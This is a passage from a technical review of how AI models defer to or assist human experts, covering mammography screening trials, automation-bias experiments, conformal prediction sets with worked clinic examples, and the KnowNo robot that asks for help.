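The PRAIM study examined Leibig and colleagues' two-threshold design in ordinary practice, using later software from the same company. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for 461,818 women whom 119 radiologists screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, a "safety net" showed a warning and marked the suspicious area if a radiologist judged the mammogram unsuspicious. The software gave no prediction for the rest. Two radiologists still read every mammogram.

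After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. They recalled 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. But more than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become invasive. The increase in invasive cancers was small enough to be due to chance.

The adjustment matters because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software. Some used it to read the mammograms tagged normal and then switched to their old software for the others, partly because the old software had better zoom. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis and weight the examinations to make the two groups comparable. Before weighting, recalls were clearly higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. The finding that AI did not increase recalls therefore depends on the weighting,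 although it held up under several alternative methods.

In their simulation, Leibig and colleagues assumed that radiologists would accept every safety-net warning. In PRAIM, radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 warnings they saw, and the accepted warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Some of the rejected warnings may have been correct, and Eisemann and colleagues planned to follow the women for two to three years to find out.

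Another simulation assumed that nobody read the mammograms tagged normal and that radiologists read the rest as they did in the study. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower. In the AI group, radiologists had recalled 1,905 women despite a normal tag and found 20 cancers among them, so leaving those mammograms unread would have avoided the recalls but missed the cancers.

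Other non-randomised results are in the same direction. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, cites a study in which AI-supported reading was associated with 17% more detected cancers, 34% less reading and 32% fewer false positives.

### Risk of disease and doubt about the answer

A screening score ranks mammograms by how likely they are to show cancer, whereas Chow's rule ranks cases by how likely the model's answer is to be wrong. If a mammogram has a 99% probability of cancer, the model is unlikely to be wrong about it, so Chow's rule would let the model answer, while MASAI's rule sends it to two readers.

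In screening, ranking mammograms by risk and ranking them by uncertainty give mostly the same order because cancer is rare. Lång and colleagues report that radiologists found cancer in only 28% of the 490 mammograms with the highest scores. Answering "no cancer" for that whole group would be right more often than answering "cancer", but it would still be wrong 28% of the time. For nearly all mammograms, a higher risk therefore also means a higher chance of error, and radiologists in MASAI gave extra attention to roughly the cases that an uncertainty rule would have picked. In a clinic where half the patients have the disease, the highest-risk patients could be among the easiest to diagnose, and a designer could learn much less from MASAI's results.

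A single score also doesn't show why a model is uncertain. A mammogram may get a middling score because it shows a faint lump or because the image is unlike anything in the training data. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) used a separate measure of diagnostic uncertainty to choose which patients to defer. When diagnosing fluid around the lungs from chest X-rays, their method deferred 36% of patients, while a learning-to-defer method without that measure deferred 69%. Both reached the same F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms. The study tested the algorithms but did not test doctors working with the system.

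At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, and two did in PRAIM, so neither study tested full deferral, in which the model settles some cases alone. The studies are good evidence about using a model's score to decide how much human attention a case gets, but only indirect evidence about full deferral.

### What changes in the pile of cases

Sorting by score gives readers a very different mix of cases. Lång and colleagues counted the cancers at each risk level among roughly the first 40,000 women in MASAI's AI group.

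| Risk score | Women | Cancers found | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 1 in about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 1 in 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 1 in 14 |

A radiologist who expects cancer in one mammogram in 14 is probably more willing to recall a woman than a radiologist who expects it in one in 1,000. Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the scores partly for this reason, hoping they would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk mammograms and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, and the researchers concluded that the scores had not biased readers harmfully. But the false-positive rate does not measure how many cancers radiologists missed because a low score reassured them. The later count of interval cancers is better evidence of that, and there was no large increase.

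Deferred cases are also harder, so a person's usual accuracy is a poor guide to how well they will do on them. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied a model that looked for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. The model deferred 1% of the photographs. It was right on 57.7% of those and 97.8% of the rest. Individual volunteers had labelled about 96% of ordinary photographs correctly, but online participants in the experiment got about 60% right on a selection of deferred ones, where guessing would have given 50%.

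Hard cases also take longer to check, so the percentage of time saved is smaller than the percentage of cases removed. Bondi and colleagues estimated that their rule would leave people about 1,000 photographs a month to check instead of 109,000. They estimated that a difficult photograph takes 5 to 10 seconds and an easy one takes 1 second. If each remaining photograph took 10 seconds, the rule would reduce the number of photographs by 99% and the time spent checking them by just over 90%.

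The same applies to mammograms. In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others. If those times held for all examinations, automating the 57% tagged normal would save about 43% of the reading time. MASAI did not measure time. The readings it removed were second readings of lower-risk mammograms, which are probably quick, so the radiologists' time may have fallen by less than 44%.

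### What to tell the person

Bondi and colleagues also tested what to show people when a model defers. Each of 198 online participants judged whether an animal was present in 80 deferred photographs, 20 under each of four conditions: no message, a note that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, and both the note and the prediction.

With no message, participants were right 58.4% of the time. The note alone raised this to 61.9%. Calculating from the published averages gives about 56% with the prediction alone and 59% with both the prediction and the note. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the note made people concentrate harder, but they did not test this.

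Showing the prediction did harm because people and the model tended to make mistakes on the same photographs. Without seeing the prediction, people already agreed with the model on 70% of the photographs it got right, so a correct prediction could improve few answers. They agreed with it on only 45% of those it got wrong, so a wrong prediction could change more answers. Showing the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong.

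The size of this harm depends on the choice of photographs, which the researchers picked so that the model was right on exactly half. Across all the deferred photographs, the model was right on 57.7%. If the two effects had stayed the same, the harm from showing its predictions on that full set would have been less than one point. The experiment gives a reason to hide predictions on deferred cases, but not a strong one if the model is still right fairly often.

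A later experiment with clinicians found that a notice of deferral can do harm. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians in nine US states written cases, based on real ones, of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how they would treat them. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease), or any combination of them. Clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. They were randomly assigned to see either a prediction for every condition or the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions likely to be wrong. The table covers only the conditions on which the model deferred or would have deferred.

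| | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown, usually wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Model deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferral stopped the model from prompting unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed ones than they had without AI. The fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. The clinicians had acknowledged beforehand that a deferral did not mean the condition was absent. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have taken it that way, or that the predictions for other conditions drew their attention. The second possibility would help explain the difference from the Serengeti experiment, where there was only one question about each photograph.

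The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or haste later in the survey could also account for some of the missed treatments. The deferrals were unrealistically good because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. About 89% of the hidden predictions were wrong. A real deferral rule would hide more correct predictions and show more wrong ones.

Experience with AI tools may reduce the problem. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice and by only 2 points among those who had. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so familiarity with AI may not explain the difference.

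Few trials follow people long enough to see how their behaviour changes with repeated use. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They recommend comparing people who have had help all along with people receiving it for the first time, and measuring how people perform after the help is removed. In screening, radiologists may learn which warnings to trust, but Lång and colleagues caution that evidence of the AI's safety could lead them to rely on it too much.

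## How a prediction set is built and what it guarantees

A prediction set, the alternative to deferral, contains the answers that pass a cut-off. Conformal prediction computes that cut-off from a calibration set, which consists of labelled cases not used to train the model. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces the method to work by Vovk, Gammerman and others in the late 1990s. The version most people use, split conformal prediction, dates from 2002.

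### Computing the cut-off

Suppose the online clinic has m old photographs with confirmed diagnoses. For each one, it calculates a conformal score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. The score is close to 0 if that probability was high and close to 1 if it was low.

The clinic then chooses an error level α, the share of sets that may miss the true diagnosis, and sorts the m conformal scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off is the score in position ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new photograph, the set includes every diagnosis whose conformal score is at or below the cut-off.

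With m = 19 and α = 0.1, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th lowest score is 0.80, a diagnosis needs a probability of at least 0.20 to enter the set. The table applies this threshold to the rash photograph.

| Diagnosis | Model's probability | Conformal score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eczema | 0.46 | 0.54 | yes |
| Psoriasis | 0.31 | 0.69 | yes |
| Ringworm | 0.15 | 0.85 | no |
| Lichen planus | 0.05 | 0.95 | no |
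| Drug rash | 0.03 | 0.97 | no |

The calibration photographs must not have been used to train the model. A network gives unusually high probabilities to the true diagnoses of its training photographs, so a cut-off based on those photographs would be too strict and the sets would miss the true diagnosis too often. An older version, full conformal prediction, doesn't need separate calibration cases, but it retrains the model for every possible answer to every new case, which is rarely practical with a large network.

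As Hullman and colleagues note, split conformal prediction requires no assumption about how the training cases relate to the calibration cases. A clinic can therefore buy a model trained on another country's patients and calibrate it on its own patients.

### Why the sets reach their target

The proof needs one assumption, exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new case were equally likely to arrive in any order. This holds when all the cases are drawn independently at random from the same population of patients.

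The new patient's true diagnosis has a conformal score, even though nobody knows the diagnosis yet. If we sort this score with the 19 calibration scores from lowest to highest, and no two are equal, it is equally likely to land in any of the 20 positions, because any order of the 20 cases was equally likely. The set contains the true diagnosis if the new score is no higher than the 18th lowest calibration score. This happens exactly when the new score lands in one of the first 18 positions, so the probability is 18/20, or 90%.

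The same argument works for any m and α. If k is the position of the cut-off, coverage is k/(m + 1). Rounding up adds less than 1 to (m + 1)(1 − α), so

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the true answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(m + 1).

The formula uses m + 1 because the new case is ranked along with the m calibration cases. With 100 calibration cases and α = 0.1, taking the 90th lowest score would give coverage of 90/101, just under 90%, so the formula takes the 91st. With fewer than nine calibration cases at the same α, the position is past the end of the list, and only a set containing every diagnosis keeps the guarantee.

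The lower bound still holds when scores tie, but the upper bound can fail. For example, a model might give each of the five diagnoses a probability of 0.20 for every photograph. Every conformal score is then 0.80, so the cut-off is also 0.80. Every set therefore contains all five diagnoses, and coverage is 100%. Breaking ties at random restores the upper bound.

Even a useless model meets the coverage guarantee, because the proof does not depend on the model's quality. A poor model needs larger sets to reach the same coverage, however, so two systems can both have 90% coverage when only one produces sets small enough to help a doctor.

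The 90% is also an average over the calibration sets that the clinic might have drawn, but the clinic draws only one and uses it for thousands of patients. For independent cases without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact distribution of the clinic's long-run coverage. With 19 calibration cases, there is about an 8% chance that this coverage is below 80%. With 999 cases, the coverage is between about 88% and 92% for 95% of possible calibration sets. The average guarantee also assumes that the clinic chose α without looking at the calibration set. Straitouri and colleagues had to account for this when they tuned α to suit an expert.

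### What 90% coverage leaves open

The 90% guarantee is an average over all such patients, and the probability for a particular patient can be higher or lower. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the set of eczema and psoriasis for the rash photograph contains the true diagnosis with probability 0.46 + 0.31 = 0.77. A photograph with a top probability of 0.98 would then get a set with only one diagnosis, which is correct with probability 0.98. Hullman and colleagues point to applied papers that wrongly call these sets "personalized" measures of uncertainty.

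Coverage can differ between groups for the same reason. Suppose 740 of 1,000 patients have common rashes and 260 have unusual ones. If the sets contain the true diagnosis for 97% of the first group and 70% of the second, they succeed for about 718 and 182 patients. The total is about 900, which meets the promised 90%, but 30% of the patients with unusual rashes get a set without their diagnosis.

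Coverage can also differ between short and long sets. Suppose that 600 patients get singletons, 85% of which are right, and 400 get longer sets, 97.5% of which contain the true diagnosis. Overall coverage is again 90%, but a doctor who treats singletons as near-certain would have the wrong diagnosis for about one in seven of those 600 patients.

A guarantee for every individual patient would be much more useful, but no method can give one without further assumptions unless its sets are practically worthless. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues proves this with a thought experiment. Suppose a second population is identical to the real one, except that one patient in a billion sends a particular photograph and always has a particular diagnosis, however absurd for that photograph. A method that guarantees 90% coverage for every patient in every population must include that diagnosis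 for that photograph at least 90% of the time in the second population. But a sample of a thousand cases from this population would almost never contain one of these patients, so it would almost always look like a sample from the real population. The method must therefore include the absurd diagnosis about as often in the real population, and the same is true of every other photograph and diagnosis.

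The argument depends on the clinic almost certainly never having seen the photograph before. Guarantees are possible for categories that come up often. The clinic could compute a separate cut-off for each true diagnosis, or for each of a few patient groups defined in advance, but each category would need enough calibration cases of its own. If the clinic wanted 90% coverage for patients who have lichen planus but had only eight such cases, it would have to put lichen planus in every set.

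### Empty sets

A set can also be empty. Suppose the model's top answer is right 95% of the time and the clinic asks for 90% coverage. Diagnoses enter the set in order of probability, so any set that isn't empty includes the top answer. Giving every photograph a set with only the top answer would therefore already provide 95% coverage. To bring coverage down to 90%, the procedure has to leave at least 5% of the sets empty, starting with the photographs whose top answers have the lowest probabilities. A cut-off of 0.40, for example, admits only diagnoses with a probability of 0.60 or more, so the rash photograph would get an empty set.

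A doctor could easily take an empty set to mean that the patient has none of the five conditions, when the model was only unsure which one it was. Under strict use, the doctor would have nothing to choose from. The clinic can ask for higher coverage or always include the model's top answer, which cannot lower coverage.

### When new cases are different

Exchangeability fails if the new cases differ systematically from the calibration cases. Suppose the clinic's patients start using phones with a different camera, and the true diagnosis now has a conformal score above 0.80 in 25% of cases instead of 10%. With the old cut-off, coverage drops to 75%. The doctor may see no sign of this, because the sets get longer only if the model spreads its probability over more diagnoses. If the model gives high probability to wrong diagnoses for the new photographs, the sets could get shorter.

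Recalibrating on photographs from the new camera would restore the guarantee, though perhaps with longer sets, but it requires new confirmed diagnoses. Hullman and colleagues describe two other approaches. If the clinic knows how its patients have changed, it can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones. Alternatively, it can keep adjusting the cut-off according to how often recent sets left out the correct diagnosis, which works only if the correct diagnoses arrive reasonably soon.

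Guarantees also exist for data that are not exchangeable, but they are weaker. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) replaces the lower bound of 1 − α with 1 − α − η, where η is an extra allowance for error. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.03, the guaranteed coverage would fall from 90% to 87%.

### Scores that give hard cases longer sets

If the model's probabilities are accurate, the plain score of 1 minus the probability gives the shortest sets on average for a given coverage. It does this partly by covering easy cases more than 90% of the time and hard cases less, because a hard case needs several diagnoses to reach 90% and each one adds little probability. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) warns of this pattern.

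Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020) proposed a different score in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, and the method became known as adaptive prediction sets (APS). APS goes down the model's ranking and adds diagnoses until their probabilities reach a chosen total. If the probabilities were accurate, a total of 0.90 would be enough to include the correct diagnosis 90% of the time. They often aren't, so APS uses the calibration set to choose the total. If sets with a total of 0.93 include the correct diagnosis for 90% of the calibration cases, the cut-off is 0.93.

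In the exact version, the score of a diagnosis is the total probability of those ranked above it, plus u times its own probability, where u is a random number between 0 and 1 drawn separately for each patient. With u = 0.5, the scores for the rash photograph are 0.23 for eczema, 0.615 for psoriasis, 0.845 for ringworm, 0.945 for lichen planus and 0.985 for drug rash, so a cut-off of 0.90 includes the first three. Over all values of u, the set includes ringworm about 87% of the time, which raises the coverage for this photograph from 0.77 with the plain score to 0.77 + 0.87 × 0.15 = 0.90.

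Romano and colleagues tested both scores on simulated cases with ten possible labels and a 90% coverage target. Even with the true probabilities, the plain score's coverage was well below 90% for some kinds of case. For those cases, APS reached the target with the true probabilities and came close with a model's estimates. Its sets were slightly larger than the plain score's. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) also notes that APS tends to spread coverage more evenly than other conformal methods, even with imperfect probabilities.

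Exactly equal coverage requires leaving the set empty for some easy cases. If a photograph's top probability is 0.98, a set containing only the top answer would be right 98% of the time, which is above the 90% target. To bring coverage down to 90%, the random number empties the set for about 8% of such photographs. Doctors would not want a system to withhold its surest answers at random, so designers usually keep at least the top answer and accept coverage above the target.

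APS has a more serious problem when there are many labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, tested it on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. With one network and a 90% target, the sets averaged 19 labels. A network gives hundreds of unlikely classes tiny probabilities, and their order is mostly random. When the true class is among them, its APS score is close to 1. If this happens often enough in the calibration set, the cut-off rises and every set has to include classes far down the ranking.

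Their solution, regularized adaptive prediction sets (RAPS), adds a penalty to the APS score:

λ × max(0, rank − k),

where the designer chooses λ and k. With k = 2 and λ = 0.1, the third diagnosis has 0.1 added to its score, the fourth 0.2 and the fifth 0.3. For the rash photograph with u = 0.5, ringworm's score rises from 0.845 to 0.945. The calibration scores include the penalty too, so the guarantee still holds, but the cut-off may change. If it came out at 0.92, the set would now contain only eczema and psoriasis. On ImageNet, RAPS reduced the average from 19 labels to 2 at the same coverage.

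### Compared with a list of fixed length

A designer could instead show every doctor the model's top three answers. A top-k list like this can also have a coverage guarantee if the designer uses the calibration set to find how long the list must be.

Unlike a fixed top-3 list, a conformal set can be short when the case is easy. In an invented example, 700 patients are easy for the model to diagnose and 300 are hard. Among the easy ones, the true diagnosis ranks first in 96% of cases, second in 3% and third in 1%. Among the hard ones, it ranks first in 45%, second in 20%, third in 15%, fourth in 12% and fifth in 8%. The table compares a top-3 list with sets that contain one diagnosis for easy patients and four for hard ones.

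| | Top-3 list | Sets of one or four |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Coverage, all patients | 94.0% | 94.8% |
| Coverage, easy patients | 100% | 96% |
| Coverage, hard patients | 80% | 92% |

The sets of varying length are shorter on average and miss far fewer of the hard diagnoses. Varying the length helps only if the model's probabilities show which patients are hard to diagnose. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that RAPS, with the right λ and k, always does at least as well as a list of fixed length. This is partly because a heavy enough penalty on every rank after the third makes RAPS nearly the same as a top-3 list.

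### Whether sets grow when experts disagree

An expert is likely to read a long set as a sign that the case is ambiguous. Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, tested whether that reading is justified. They trained three networks to sort images of cervical cells, from smears taken at a hospital in rural Kenya, into four categories: normal, low-grade abnormality, high-grade abnormality and artefact. Four cytology specialists each labelled all 438 test images, and the majority label counted as the truth. The specialists agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), so the test images contained plenty of ambiguity.

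The table shows the coverage and the average set size, with the range over the three networks.

| Target | Plain score | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 89–93%, 1.60–1.85 labels | 94–96%, 2.08–2.27 labels | 97–98%, 2.21–2.47 labels |
| 90% | 81–86%, 1.25–1.46 labels | 91–94%, 1.71–1.93 labels | 92–94%, 1.71–2.02 labels |
| 80% | 68–71%, 0.92–0.95 labels | 86–89%, 1.44–1.55 labels | 89–93%, 1.54–1.82 labels |

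The plain score missed its target every time, by up to 12 points, probably because the test images were not exchangeable with the calibration images. The test images came from different slides, and 9% of them showed high-grade abnormalities, compared with under 4% of the calibration images. There were only 25 test slides, so chance may also have contributed. At the 80% target, the plain score's sets averaged less than one label, so at least one in twenty was empty.

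APS came much closer to its targets or exceeded them, partly because this version always keeps the label that takes the total past the cut-off. The plain score's sets are smaller in the table mainly because they covered fewer images. With one of the networks, both methods covered 89% of images using sets of about the same size. The plain score averaged 1.60 labels at the 95% target, and APS averaged 1.57 at an 85% target. The task had only four labels, so there weren't many unlikely classes to enlarge the APS sets.

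To test whether set size reflects ambiguity, Hagos and colleagues compared the size of each set with the number of different labels that the four specialists had given the image. At the 95% target, the two numbers matched for between 57.5% and 92.9% of images, depending on the network and the method. APS gave the best result, with sets that had about two labels on average. If the specialists also gave two labels to most images, sets that always had two labels would match just as well, even though their size would not vary with ambiguity. A simulation in the same paper gives better evidence that set size can reflect ambiguity, because APS sets grew steadily as the researchers moved points from three separate clusters closer together.

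The sets matched the specialists' labels much less often in content than in size. Only about a third contained exactly the labels the specialists had given. If two specialists call an image normal and two call it low-grade, a set of "normal" and "artefact" has the right size but misrepresents which labels are in doubt. The guarantee still holds, because it concerns only the one true label, not whether the other labels in the set are reasonable. Real smears may be harder still, because the researchers left out images on which no two specialists agreed.

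Set size was also a poor indicator of unfamiliar images. When Hagos and colleagues added noise to the test images, the sets became clearly larger for only one of the three networks. When they used images of bone marrow cells, which fit none of the cervical cell categories, the sets again grew for only one network, but a different one.

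## Using prediction sets to decide when to ask, and whom

A system can use the size of a prediction set to decide when to defer. If the set contains one answer, the system acts on it. If the set contains several answers or none, a person takes the case. The online clinic would send out a diagnosis of eczema if that were the only diagnosis in the set, but it would refer the rash photograph to the doctor because its set contains both eczema and psoriasis. This rule is simple and needs no data on the doctor, but sets with one answer may contain the correct answer less often than prediction sets do overall.

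### Errors among the singletons

Suppose the clinic sets α at 0.05 and 400 of 1,000 patients get singletons. About 50 of the 1,000 sets miss the true diagnosis. If the misses are spread evenly, 20 of them are singletons, and 5% of the automatic diagnoses are wrong. If all 50 are singletons, 12.5% of the automatic diagnoses are wrong, and coverage is still 95%.

When there are only two possible answers, this worst case always happens unless some sets are empty. A set with both answers can't miss and an empty set always does, so every other miss is a wrong singleton. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, prove that the error rate among singletons is then

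(α − share of empty sets) / share of singletons.

With no empty sets, this gives 0.05/0.40 = 12.5%. If 2% of the sets are empty, it gives 7.5%. When there are more than two possible answers, sets containing two or more can also miss the correct one, so the formula gives only an upper limit.

The clinic can estimate this rate for a batch of new patients without knowing their diagnoses, because it only needs to count the empty sets and the singletons. But the formula assumes that exactly 5% of sets miss the correct diagnosis, and the actual share varies with the calibration set. With 999 calibration cases, there is about a 1 in 40 chance that more than 6.4% of sets miss, which would raise the rate from 12.5% to 16%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues criticise earlier papers for ignoring this variation. They also show that raising α doesn't always produce more singletons, because sets eventually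 become empty instead. In one of their tests, no value of α gave singletons for more than about 40% of cases.

With more than two answers, singletons often do better than the upper limit, because models tend to be most accurate when most confident. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) found that singletons for seven kinds of skin lesion were right more often than the target coverage. They still advise against the rule, because conformal prediction doesn't control how accurate singletons are. They recommend setting a threshold on the model's top score and using labelled cases to bound the error rate above it, as Geifman and El-Yaniv did.

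The same extra calibration works for singletons. The clinic takes fresh cases with known diagnoses, keeps those whose prediction sets are singletons, and counts how many are wrong. If 8 of 400 are wrong, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3.6%. If that is too high, it can lower α and test again, correcting for the repeated tests. The drawback is the amount of labelled data required. When 40% of sets are singletons, the clinic needs about 1,000 labelled cases to get 400 singletons.

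Other methods account for the selection when building the sets. *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (2024) limits the expected share of misses among the sets a user selects as informative, for example because they are short. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (Solomon, Roquain and colleagues, 2026) derives the best policy for this when the probabilities are known, then calibrates it for real data. If the clinic counted only singletons as informative and set the limit at 5%, it could expect at most 5% of its automatic diagnoses to be wrong.

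### A robot that asks for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses the singleton rule in KnowNo, a system in which a language model plans a robot's actions. Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one on it. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question with these five options, each labelled with a letter, and its probabilities for the letters become the scores. The multiple-choice format matters because, as Lin and colleagues note, free text has an extremely large number of possible outputs.

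Ren and colleagues computed the cut-off from 400 scenarios with known correct actions. If only one option passes the cut-off, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose from the set of options that passed, and the person stops the robot if the right action isn't there. If the person always answers correctly, the plan fails only when the set doesn't contain the right action, so 85% coverage means at least 85% of plans succeed.

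A task with several steps needs a stricter cut-off, because 95% coverage at each of three steps guarantees only 85% coverage for the whole task. KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole tasks. It scores each calibration task by the step where the model gave the right action its lowest probability. A cut-off based on these scores gives a coverage guarantee for all the steps of a new task together.

The table shows results with real robots. The researchers built the uncalibrated sets by adding options until their total probability reached a fixed threshold. They tuned this threshold in simulation so that the plans would succeed as often as KnowNo's.

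| | Plan correct | Task completed | How often the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, target 75%: KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food: uncalibrated sets | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food: no help | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen tasks, target 85%: KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen tasks: uncalibrated sets | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen tasks: no help | 62% | 51% | never |

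KnowNo met its targets for correct plans and asked for help less often than methods that used uncalibrated sets. But it asked at least once in 92% of the food-sorting trials, partly because the researchers deliberately made the instructions ambiguous. In the kitchen, the robot also failed to carry out some correct plans, and the guarantee does not cover such failures.

KnowNo's guarantee has the same gap as the clinic's. In the kitchen, 13% of plans were wrong, and the robot acted without asking in 33% of tasks. If every wrong plan came from those tasks, the robot would have been wrong in 39% of the tasks it planned alone. Errors made without asking are also more dangerous, because a person who sees a set without the right action can stop the robot, but nobody checks a set with only one action.

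The main experiments used Google's PaLM 2, which is far weaker than the models of 2026. When the researchers tried OpenAI's GPT-3.5, it was biased towards the last two options, whatever they were. Its plans were still correct 87% of the time, but it needed help in 86% of tasks. With calibration, a worse model leads to more questions instead of more failures. A better model should ask fewer questions, but it would still need to ask which bowl a person meant when two were suitable.

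Ren and colleagues suggested designing sets to be singletons as often as possible, so that the robot interrupts people less. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) does this for classifiers by trading off average set size against the number of singletons while keeping coverage fixed. It doesn't limit the error rate among those singletons.

Research on language models has since extended the approach beyond robots. Lin and colleagues describe a method that samples free-text answers and uses calibration to decide when to stop sampling and which answers to keep, so that the set probably contains an acceptable one. Three papers that build on this literature and cite KnowNo are *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (2025), *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026), and *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation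 with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026), which covers groups of models that deliberate together.

### Deferring first, then building the sets

In *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022) decide which cases to defer before building the sets, the reverse of the singleton rule's order. The expert handles the deferred cases without a set and sees a prediction set for each of the others. The system uses Mozannar and Sontag's "defer" label to choose which cases to defer, removes the cases it would defer from the calibration set, and computes the cut-off from the rest. The coverage guarantee then applies to exactly the cases for which the expert sees a set.

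The sets usually get shorter because the hardest calibration cases no longer affect the threshold. Suppose the true diagnosis has a probability below 0.20 for 100 of 1,000 calibration photographs, so a threshold of 0.20 gives 90% coverage. The system defers 200 photographs, including 80 of those 100. At the old threshold, only 20 of the remaining 800 sets would miss the true diagnosis, so coverage would be 97.5%. The clinic can raise the threshold until 80 sets miss it, which brings coverage back to 90%. If the new threshold is 0.35, a photograph with the same probabilities as the rash photograph gets a set with only eczema, instead of eczema and psoriasis.

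Babbar and colleagues offer a proof that the remaining sets contain fewer wrong labels if the model does better on the cases it keeps. The proof has a gap: it assumes that a higher average probability for the true label also means a higher threshold. The threshold depends on the hardest tenth of cases, which could stay hard while the average improves.

In their experiments, though, the sets did shrink. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, deferring 20% of cases reduced the average set from 3.3 labels to 2.1 with the plain score and from 4.6 to 2.9 with APS, at a 90% coverage target. The simulated expert was right 70% of the time. Online participants also did better with this scheme than with ordinary sets. But the scheme leaves fewer cases for calibration, so a designer who defers 20% of cases needs about 25% more calibration cases to keep coverage as stable as before.

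### Choosing among several experts

A set also shows which answers are in doubt, and some experts may be better than others at telling those answers apart. In *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) accept the model's answer when the set contains only one, and otherwise use the set to choose an expert. For each expert, they take the past cases where both the true answer and the expert's answer are in the current set, and compute the share the expert got right.

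For example, suppose doctor A diagnoses 85% of all patients correctly and doctor B 75%. The prediction set for a photograph contains eczema and psoriasis. On past cases involving only those two diagnoses, doctor A was right 32 times out of 40 and doctor B 38 times, so the system sends the photograph to doctor B.

This measure excludes cases where the expert gave an answer outside the set. A doctor who diagnosed half of the eczema and psoriasis patients with ringworm and the other half correctly would get a perfect score. The method also assumes that an expert is equally good at all cases with the same true label, whereas learned deferral can detect that a doctor struggles with particular kinds of cases, such as faint eczema.

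Its advantage is that it needs little data and no training. On CIFAR-10H, Bary and colleagues used 1,500 labels per expert, compared with 50,000 for the learned methods. On HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images, they used 840, compared with 8,000. Their totals include 700 labels for choosing the α that gave the highest accuracy. The table shows results with one of three networks.

| | CIFAR-10H: accuracy | CIFAR-10H: cases sent to experts | Skin lesions: accuracy | Skin lesions: cases sent to experts |
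|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 91.7% | 0% | 81.2% | 0% |
| Best single expert | 99.0% | 100% | 80.6% | 100% |
| Expert chosen by set | 99.2% | 49% | 89.6% | 39% |
| Best learned deferral | 99.6% | 100% | 89.2% | 15% |

On CIFAR-10H, using the prediction set to choose the expert was almost as accurate as learned deferral and needed experts for only half the cases. On skin lesions, the two methods were about equally accurate, but learned deferral sent far fewer cases to experts. Learned deferral had an advantage there because its training also improved the classifier by four to five points. The nine skin experts were simulated, with accuracies from 14% to 80%, so the result doesn't show how well the method would choose among real dermatologists.

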